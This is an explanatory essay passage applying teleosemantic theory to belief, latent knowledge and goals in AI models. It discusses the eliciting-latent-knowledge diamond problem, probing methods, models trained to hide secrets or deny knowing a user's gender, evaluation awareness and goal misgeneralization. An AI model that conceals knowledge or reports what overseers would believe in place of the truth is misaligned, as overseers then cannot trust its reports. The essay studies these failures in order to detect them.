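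### The network, the assistant and the role

If a chatbot playing Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth, the believer might be the network, the assistant character that fine-tuning gave it, or the role of Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black looked for belief in such roles. They gave 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B and tested false claims that each persona would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. The model took on the personas convincingly, and with only a prompt it answered every question about its identity in character.

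They then measured how far each kind of training moved the false claims on a truth probe, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also measured how often the model maintained a claim after being told that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

| Training | Shift on the truth probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
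|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, which also trains the model on a description of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful advice that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The first two rows still show that a model can speak fluently as Darwin while rarely drawing on Darwin's mistakes elsewhere, and that deeper training changes this. The challenge test alone is a doubtful measure of belief. When challenged, the misaligned model stood by only 35% of the ordinary truths it had asserted, which is weak evidence that it doubted the rest.

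*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* examines the assistant character rather than a temporary role. Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood, for example about which substances an enzyme needs. If the network works by predicting what its assistant character would say, it should repeat the falsehood when the prompt calls it Qwen3 but not when the prompt calls it Claude. If there is nothing beyond the character, the network should use everything it has learned, whichever name the prompt uses.

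The results were mixed. The model adopted harmless falsehoods more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, though only to a moderate extent. It mostly avoided falsehoods that could hurt a user, such as one about how a toxic gas forms. A neutral predictor of Qwen3 would treat the two kinds alike, unless Qwen3 seemed less likely to believe the harmful ones. The model may also have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate the Qwen3 described in the documents. The researchers conclude that the model is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3.

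Consumer semantics can distinguish a role the model is temporarily playing from the other two candidates. When the model plays Aristotle, the mechanisms that produce his lines succeed if the lines suit him, so a state that guides only those mechanisms represents what Aristotle would say. It becomes a belief about the Sun only if it also guides mechanisms whose success depends on the truth about the Sun.

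The theory gives less guidance on whether a belief belongs to the network or the assistant. Training changes the weights, so on the historical approach, functions belong primarily to mechanisms in the network. But training that scores answers keeps those weights because of how well the assistant answered. Ordinarily, the same states guide the same consumers whether we call the believer the network or the assistant, so there is no reason to count two believers.

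In the enzyme experiment, the network may believe the falsehood or may only attribute it to Qwen3. If the network uses "Qwen3 believes this" only to predict what Qwen3 would write, it is attributing an opinion to a character, as a reader attributes opinions to Hamlet. If it uses the falsehood itself in calculations and plans whenever it acts as Qwen3, it has a belief that is active only in that role. Its answers to questions can't show which of these happened. Researchers would have to find the state that represents the falsehood and trace what uses it, as Steele and colleagues did with the colour of Anna's cup.

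### Which verdicts come in degrees

Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain has low confidence, but their state is not 60% of a belief. The same goes for the weight of evidence. An estimate based on 2 coin tosses is easier to overturn than one based on 40, but both can be beliefs about the coin.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards come in degrees in a different sense. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Consumer semantics can explain why, because a state can guide some of the consumers that need the truth and not others. The false law of gravity, for example, guided problem-solving but not the checking of a text. There may be no exact number of such consumers that a state must guide to be a belief.

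What a particular consumer needs from a state is usually not a matter of degree. A mechanism that predicts Anna's answer needs her opinion about the cup's colour, not the actual colour. The state that guides it is therefore not a weak belief that the cup is blue, even if it strongly affects the output. Researchers may be unsure which kind of consumer they have found, especially when the same layers serve both purposes, but their uncertainty doesn't make the state a partial belief.

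## Does consumer semantics help in eliciting latent knowledge?

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and may use but does not report. Eliciting it means getting the model to answer questions truthfully about what it knows, even when people can't check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system learns from people which predicted videos look good, then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave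 a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it, the predictor would probably have to infer that someone would tamper with the camera.

### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened, and gradient descent trains the reporter to match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully when people can't tell.

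Training could produce a direct translator, which finds the states that track the diamond and converts them into an answer. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator can look up where the diamond is. But training could also produce a human simulator, which takes the predicted video and calculates what a person watching it would conclude. They disagree when the video is misleading, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate with two worlds that look the same on camera. Adding an obvious theft gives three cases:

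| What happens | What the video shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answer in every labelled case, so they have the same loss and the labels can't be used to choose between them. The small network that could not separate truth from familiar wording had the same problem, because its training data never contained one without the other.

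Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss than the translator. Suppose each reporter gives its answer a probability of 0.99, so that its loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 when the label agrees and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 when it doesn't. If a fake video fools people in 2 of 1,000 cases, the translator's average loss is about 0.019, while the simulator's is 0.010 because it copies the mistakes.

Better data only partly solves the problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. One that imitates a viewer who has thought of every trick a person could devise would get them right but still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator answers "Yes" whenever the video shows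 the diamond. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can also vary its answers by randomizing them.

### A new consumer

In the predictor, early stages produce states that describe the scene, and later stages, the original consumers, use those states to compute the video. Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it, and the screen later rips. To predict the empty pedestal behind the rip, the later stages need a state that tracks the theft. If training kept the state because it helped in cases like this, then according to consumer semantics its content is that the diamond is gone, and not only that certain pixels will appear. The case for this content would be much weaker if thefts never affected later footage, because tracking the diamond would then never have improved a prediction.

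The reporter is a new consumer. If its training leaves the predictor's weights fixed, that training can't change why the predictor has its states, so the states keep their content even if the reporter misreads them. But the reporter's answers get their function from its own training, which rewarded agreement with people's labels. As with ratings, people's beliefs explain these rewards more fully than the truth does. On Millikan's theory, even a direct translator may therefore have the function of giving the answer people would give. If so, a direct translator that answered "No" after a hidden theft would be right about the diamond but would fail to perform its function.

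Consumer semantics can identify the states that a good reporter should read, but it doesn't provide a training signal that makes a reporter read them. Christiano and colleagues discuss a proposal that comes close, which is to penalize a reporter for depending on states that appear late in the predictor's computation. A direct translator can use the state that tracks the theft, but a human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes later.

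In their counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. Suppose a reporter answers "Yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. It will finish earlier than the translator, but it will be wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

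The theory is more useful for testing a reporter than for training one. In a theft that people understand, researchers could locate the state that tracks the diamond and change it from "there" to "gone" while leaving the predicted video as it was, which creates the combination that the training data lacked. The reporter's answer should change if it is a direct translator but not if it is a human simulator. As usual with such interventions, the change could push activations outside their natural range. A reporter might also translate in simple cases and simulate people in complicated ones, so passing the test would be good evidence only for similar thefts.

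### Four kinds of latent information

If the predictor encodes the theft and uses it to predict the ripped screen, it represents the theft. It also seems fair to say that the predictor knows about the theft, at least if the same state can guide other processes that need the truth. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the computation robustly correlates with a fact and lowers the loss because of that correlation, which closely resembles selected use. Another is that the feature lowers the loss on the input in question, which closely resembles present use. They don't treat either sign as necessary for knowledge. An overseer would want the reporter to mention the theft.

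The predictor might instead encode the theft without using it. If no later stage has ever used the state, it only carries information, as a tree's rings do, and on Millikan's theory the model does not know about the theft. But a state that was selected for its use can still make no difference on a particular input. Suppose the thief makes the camera replay old footage forever. The video will be the same wherever the diamond is, so removing the state that tracks the diamond won't change the prediction. If we tested only this input, we would conclude that the state is unused, but it still has the function of guiding predictions about the diamond, so it still represents the theft.

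This is an important advantage of selected use, because overseers worry most about perfect tampering. They would want a report whether or not the state had ever guided anything. In the replay case, they could also ask whether the camera shows what is really happening, since the predictor has to use that fact to predict the video correctly.

Sometimes a model could compute a fact from what it has stored but never does. Suppose the predictor represents that a lock fails in freezing weather and that tonight will be freezing, but never combines the two. Then none of its states has the content that the lock will fail, and the predictor doesn't know it, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry doesn't know every theorem. An overseer would still want a warning, but producing one takes further reasoning. If the reporter does that reasoning, it reports its own conclusion rather than the predictor's.

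The last possibility is that the predictor uses concepts with no human equivalent. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and describe the world in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. To answer a question about an object, a direct translator has to check for the matching pattern of cells. The description of this pattern grows in proportion to the object's size, while people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler reporter, so penalizing complexity would favour it.

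Consumer semantics easily handles unfamiliar concepts, because a state's content depends on its consumers and its mapping rule, whether or not people have a word for that content. It is less clear whether the predictor knows that an object is present. It is natural to say that it knows this in its own terms if a short calculation on its states gives the answer, but if the calculation is very long, the case is more like the lock that fails in freezing weather.

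Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions people already understand. The overseer doesn't need to learn the predictor's concepts. Suppose a predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields, with no state for "the same chair". If someone has swapped a chair for a lookalike, the answer "the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is still wrong.

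### Is use the wrong test for safety?

Demski has suggested that, in eliciting latent knowledge, people may care about the raw information in a state, whatever the state is for. This is a serious objection to relying on consumer semantics. An overseer who ignored an accurate sign of theft because no later layer read it would be making a bad mistake. The sign need not be very accurate to be useful. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided it makes different errors.

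However, raw information includes too much. Let Z be whether the diamond is gone, x the predictor's inputs and h its activations. With the weights fixed, the inputs determine the activations, so

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; x)

The activations can't carry more information about the theft than the footage and the action sequence do. People already have both, but they don't have the information in a form they can use. The overseer therefore wants to know what the predictor has worked out, which again makes this more a question about how information is used.

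A more important reply is that many features can be read from a model's activations, and several may agree with the truth in every case people can check. The predictor might encode where the diamond is, what the footage shows, what a guard believes and what a viewer would conclude. People can't check the answers in hard cases, so they can't just pick the most accurate feature. They can instead distinguish the model's own view from the rest by how the model uses each feature. The feature that tracks the diamond should guide predictions that depend on where the diamond is, while the feature for the guard's opinion should guide predictions about the guard.

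Demski's remark is therefore right about the aim, since overseers want any information that would reveal a theft, but it gives them no way to recognize that information when they don't already know the answer.

### Searching for consistency

An early attempt to recognize it used logic instead of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that a model's representation of truth should be consistent, and that few other features would be. Their method, contrast-consistent search, appends "Yes" and "No" to each question and records the activations for both versions. It subtracts the average activations for each version, to remove the difference between the words themselves, and trains a linear probe to minimize

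L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ is its probability that the "No" version is true. The first term penalizes the probe when the two don't add up to 1. The second discourages it from avoiding that penalty by always outputting 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

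Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This suggested that the method could find latent knowledge in a model even when the model's output was wrong.

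Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is the best possible score. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe or that the probe could be linear, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

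In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about whether a film review was positive. With the language model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt didn't state her opinion and only showed that she always misclassified texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for a new text about a company.

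Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. When the prompt stated her opinion, the probes could have been detecting whether two words matched. But the researchers expect stricter consistency conditions to have the same weakness, because a model that predicts text needs to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

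The experiments support the claim that identifying a model's own view requires looking at how its states are used, but they also show that checking only whether a state affects the output would not be enough. According to Alice's prompt, everyone agreed with her and copied her answers, so her opinion was a good guide to the next word, and a state that represented it could have strongly affected the output. Researchers would have to check which state guides processes that need the review's real sentiment, such as choosing a film for someone to watch.

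### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models whose errors they controlled. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one set, models given "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

The hardest test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This resembles the position of an overseer who can label only simple, honest cases. The score was the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

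(probe's AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method, which used labels and pairs of "true" and "false" answers, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when training was not restricted to easy questions and testing to hard ones. Contrast-consistent search, whose advantage was supposed to be learning from unlabelled data, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data.

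The truth and the model's output coincide in Alice's prompts, so the probes could have learned to predict either one. On Bob's prompts, probes in middle layers mostly matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The truth could therefore still be read from inside the model when the output didn't follow it. The internal state carrying the truth could still have the function of guiding correct answers when Bob's name was present, because fine-tuning had rewarded the models for using it in Alice's prompts. In some tasks, the models may also have used the truth to produce Bob's answers, since one way to give his answer to a sum is to calculate the right total and then change a digit.

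The study also gives some support to Demski. A detector based only on the probes' normal outputs for Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An overseer could use such a warning without establishing what any state represents, but it would show only that something was unusual, not where the diamond was.

### Secrets planted by researchers

More recent tests use models that act on a fact without admitting to knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds. One gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it, another followed encoded instructions, and the third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Two of these techniques succeeded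 more than 90% of the time on the instructions and the gender. One began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model finish it, and the other had the model write the user's next message. Neither needed access to the model's internals, and techniques that read the internals also helped, but less than these two.

Cywiński and colleagues explain part of this difference by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret. The secret remains in the weights, but the activations contain little or nothing for a reporter to read. Consumer semantics suggests reading the activations while a consumer is using the secret, for example when the model is choosing advice that depends on the user's gender. The results fit this suggestion, since reading the internals raised the guesser's success in most settings when the prompts were ordinary requests.

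Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose reporters. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The method adds each activation vector v to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles learned from about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting nearby words. None of these examples included activations from a model with a secret. The oracles still named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that read internals. They identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such technique. On two of the three kinds of secret, they also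 did at least as well as the best techniques that used only text.

These are advances in reading undisclosed information, but an oracle, like any reporter, has functions of its own. It might infer a secret word from clues in the activations that the examined model never combined. Fine-tuning can also make an oracle miss a particular concept, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates. So if an oracle doesn't mention a theft, the cause may be the oracle rather than the model it examines. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses twenty secret-word models to check whether an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. Knowing this would help an overseer decide when to rely on the oracle.

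An oracle's answer can also seem to report a belief when its training doesn't support that reading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", with the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the one mentioned last. But the oracle was trained with the original recipe, which did not reward it for distinguishing what a model believes from information its activations merely carry. The answer "evaluation" may be good evidence that the activations carry information about being in evaluation, but to show that the model believes it, researchers would have to find what uses that information.

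*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting. Because the persona shares the model's weights, it may be able to use the same later layers that normally read a state, rather than learning to read it from outside. But the persona still has to learn when to report, and its training can reward only reports that someone can judge.

In all the tests with planted secrets, the researchers knew the answer. They could therefore measure success, but the tests leave out the hardest part of the diamond problem, which is that nobody can label the cases that matter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses that part by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and then asking during deployment for the output that would suit an ideal evaluator. If the model extends the pattern correctly, it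 will report thefts that no real evaluator could detect. But a model that simulates ever more careful people would also fit the training examples, and it would still give wrong answers about a theft that no person could understand.

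## What would it be for a model to have a goal?

Two systems may both represent that a thief is about to take a diamond, yet one locks the vault and the other opens the door because their goals differ. On Millikan's theory, a state is a goal if its function is to guide its consumers to bring about what it specifies. Millikan compares such a state to a blueprint, which shows builders what to make. A goal therefore needs consumers that affect what the system does, and changing what the goal specifies should change the outcome they steer the system toward.

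### Rewards, habits and other people's goals

Researchers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's actions and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total score. This score, called the reward, need not be the agent's goal. A program usually computes it outside the network, and the trained agent keeps acting after the program stops computing it. Training selects weights by their reward much as evolution selects frogs by their survival, and neither the agent nor the frog has to represent what it was selected for.

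An agent can also learn to act for the sake of later rewards without any state that specifies what it is after. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses Q-learning, a method that stores a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action. After each action, the method calculates an error and moves the stored number some way toward correcting it:

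error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored number for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose that turning right in a hallway leads to a kitchen, where opening the fridge earns 10, while turning left earns 1 and ends the episode. All the numbers start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half of the error. The first time the agent opens the fridge, the number for opening it rises to 5. The next time it turns right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the number for turning right rises to 2.25, which is more than turning left earns. The agent now prefers to turn right because of what comes later, but the 2.25 doesn't specify food, the fridge or the kitchen. At most, it directs the agent to turn right. If someone empties the fridge, the agent will keep turning right, as if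 by habit, until further trials lower the numbers.

A state can also specify someone else's goal. For example, a chess program may represent that its opponent is trying to capture its queen. The mechanisms that use this state protect the queen, and they succeed as designed only if the state is right about the opponent. The state is therefore descriptive, even though it describes a goal.

### Does a goal need a separate belief?

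The hen's call is only partly a goal, because it also indicates to her chicks where the food is. A desire for food doesn't contain that information, so it is useful only in combination with a belief about where food is.

Separate states are useful because they can combine in new ways. An agent that might have to reach any of 8 targets in any of 50 buildings could do this with 8 goals and 50 maps. With a fused state for each combination, it would need 400 states.

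Butlin describes an algorithm called R-Max that separates the two more clearly than Q-learning does. It keeps one table of which situation tends to follow each action, and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. To choose an action, it adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and starts on the one with the highest total. If someone empties the fridge, the agent only has to correct an entry in the second table, and it will immediately stop turning right.

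The first table is belief-like, since the search can succeed as designed only if the table is accurate. The second is harder to classify. It has to match the rewards that situations bring, so it describes them, but it also marks the situations that the search should aim for. Even this agent, whose parts have clearly separate functions, may not have a pure goal.

Butlin doesn't require separate states for agency. On his account, an agent is something whose outputs result from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the learning could favour an output because it led to situations in which later outputs did well. Q-learning meets this condition, but an image classifier's training doesn't, because the label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023), he argues that systems that search forward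 through a model of their environment are also capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons.

Like Millikan, Butlin derives the standards that apply to a system from history, but he distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart can pump well or badly without being an agent, whereas a goal sets a standard for what a whole system does. An agent in his sense can pursue something that none of its states specifies, as the Q-learner in the hallway does. Millikan's definition of a directive representation concerns states that guide other mechanisms, so it would not apply to this pursuit.

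### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. In the training levels, it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but appeared to pursue something other than the coin.

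Success rates alone can hide the problem because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

During training, the agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin, go right or reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was aiming for the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, so reaching the wall was not its goal.

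The same experiment helps distinguish a goal from an estimate of reward. The agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward helped train the actor. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent passed through it. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. If a high estimate had been the agent's goal, the agent should have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

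How consumer semantics applies to the actor depends on what is inside it. If the agent just tends to press "right" whatever the screen shows, it has a habit, and we don't need to assign content to any of its states. Suppose instead that one of its states tracks where the level ends and guides the agent there by different routes. In training, following this state earned a reward only because a coin lay at the end. The state then describes where the coin is and directs the agent to it, by the same reasoning that gave the beaver's splash the content "danger".

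Millikan's mapping requirement doesn't exclude the coin. Although the coin was always at the end, its distance and height relative to the agent changed, and the state changed with them, so the coin wasn't a constant background condition in the way oxygen is for the beavers.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu has the same structure. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

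According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory implies that B represents an absence of snorf, and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski objects that present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Pietroski took such implausible contents as grounds for rejecting all teleological theories. Rountree (1997) replies to him in *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions*.

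Planting the flag is like moving the coin. Each separates what a state responds to from what made the response useful.

Millikan accepts that B means something like "fewer snorf this way". She replies that the property a state represents can differ from the property that causes it. A tortoise can think that there is food in some direction, although nobody can see that a plant is nutritious. This is a good reason not to identify content with cause in general. But a tortoise that gets no nourishment from a plant may stop eating it, so nutrition can still affect how the tortoise uses its state, whereas nothing about snorf affects how a kimu uses B. The coin agent is like the kimu, because its weights no longer change and it learns nothing from running past a coin.

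In 2001, Price defended Millikan's verdict, arguing that it better explains the kimu's behavior. Price holds that the point of ascribing contents is to show that behavior is reasonable, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. One reply is that wanting to watch the sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill. Another is that Price's reading makes the kimu's response to the flag hard to explain. A creature that wants to avoid snorf has no reason to walk into a crowd of them, unless it cannot represent them correctly when something red is nearby.

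### What the agent will pursue next

The same difficulty arises if the coin agent's state means "coin this way". An agent that runs past a coin in plain view would then have the goal its designers intended but a false representation of where the coin is. If past benefit determines content, a goal that generalizes badly counts as a kind of malfunction.

This description is coherent, but it suggests the wrong remedy and gives poor predictions. People who are mistaken about where a coin is normally correct themselves when they see it, and this agent doesn't. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the reward measures, from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to pursue. They worry about the behavioral objective because an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective could do much more damage than an incompetent one. If we identified the agent's goal with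 whatever training rewarded, we would miss this danger.

People raise the same problem for the theory. They may want sex without wanting babies, although babies help to explain why the desire evolved.

One solution is to stop earlier in the chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an antelope gene that changed the shape of hemoglobin, which increased oxygen uptake, which let the animals reach richer pasture on higher ground. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects, so a theory of content needs a way to single one out. Papineau's distinction between a component's own function and the functions it shares supports choosing the nearest effect. The coin agent's steering mechanism has done its own job once the agent has moved right, so on this view the goal is "go right". This correctly predicts what happens when the coin is moved.

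This approach also fits another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. If a mechanism in the agent has the specific function of getting keys, then "get keys" is its goal, even though keys were useful only for opening chests. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it had already collected. The goal of getting keys explains why this was a mistake.

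But Papineau's approach depends on how one divides a network into components. The steering mechanism's own function may be to go right, while the whole actor's is to get the coin. The training history doesn't determine which level to use, and networks rarely have parts as distinct as a heart and lungs.

Neander's theory avoids this choice by starting from what a system responds to. On her view, selection can favour only responses that past systems were disposed to make. The kimu's mechanism was never disposed to respond to an absence of snorf, so B represents red. Similarly, if the coin agent's state never responded to coins, training can't have kept it for doing so.

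This makes present experiments relevant to the agent's training history, because they can reveal a disposition that the agent already had during training but that the training data never tested. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The state that guided it had probably been responding more to colour than to shape all along. However, Neander's theory covers sensory states, so it can imply that the agent detects yellow, but a further account has to explain why reaching yellow is the agent's goal.

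If we ignore an agent's history and identify its goal with whatever it now brings about, it is hard to say when the agent has failed. The coin agent sometimes dies on the way, and we can count this as a failure only if we have already ruled out the goal "run right until something kills you".

The training history can rule out dying as the goal, along with every other outcome that didn't contribute to past rewards. We can then test the trained agent to choose among the remaining candidates, such as the coin, the wall and the right-hand direction. Combining history with tests is the most useful approach for alignment, because it allows for an agent that fails to reach its goal and still predicts what the agent will do. But it departs from Millikan's theory, because a test done after training helps determine what the goal is.

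Developers can also prevent the tie from arising. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. The incentive to do so can be tiny. Suppose one agent always gets the coin, and another always runs right and hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. With random coins in 2% of levels, the first earns an average of 10 per level and the second earns

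10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) ≈ 9.91

The difference is less than 1%, but only the coin explains it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the agents from the earlier maze experiments. During training, a piece of cheese lay somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach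 it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most probable action at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the location of the cheese. Because the new activations came from real mazes, this result is less open to the usual doubts about steering.

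In another experiment, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured how strongly the agent favoured the path to each chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the square had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

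The researchers describe these channels as representing a goal. Millikan's discussion of honeybees suggests a more precise description. There is evidence that bees have an inner map of their surroundings, and that a dance causes them to mark the nectar on it. She argues that if bees use the mark only to fly there, it both describes where the nectar is and directs them to it. An active spot in one of the 11 channels seems both to describe where the cheese is and to direct the network there. A pure goal would specify cheese but not its location, and the network would combine it with a separate map.

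The agent shows some signs of such a separation. It sometimes ignores the cheese, and sometimes an edited spot, especially one far from its usual route to the corner. Something else in the network must therefore affect whether the agent acts on the mark.

Mini and colleagues also took the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector stood for how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go there. The results make more sense if the vector stands for the presence of cheese, since removing that information makes the agent act as if there were no cheese, while repeating it adds nothing.

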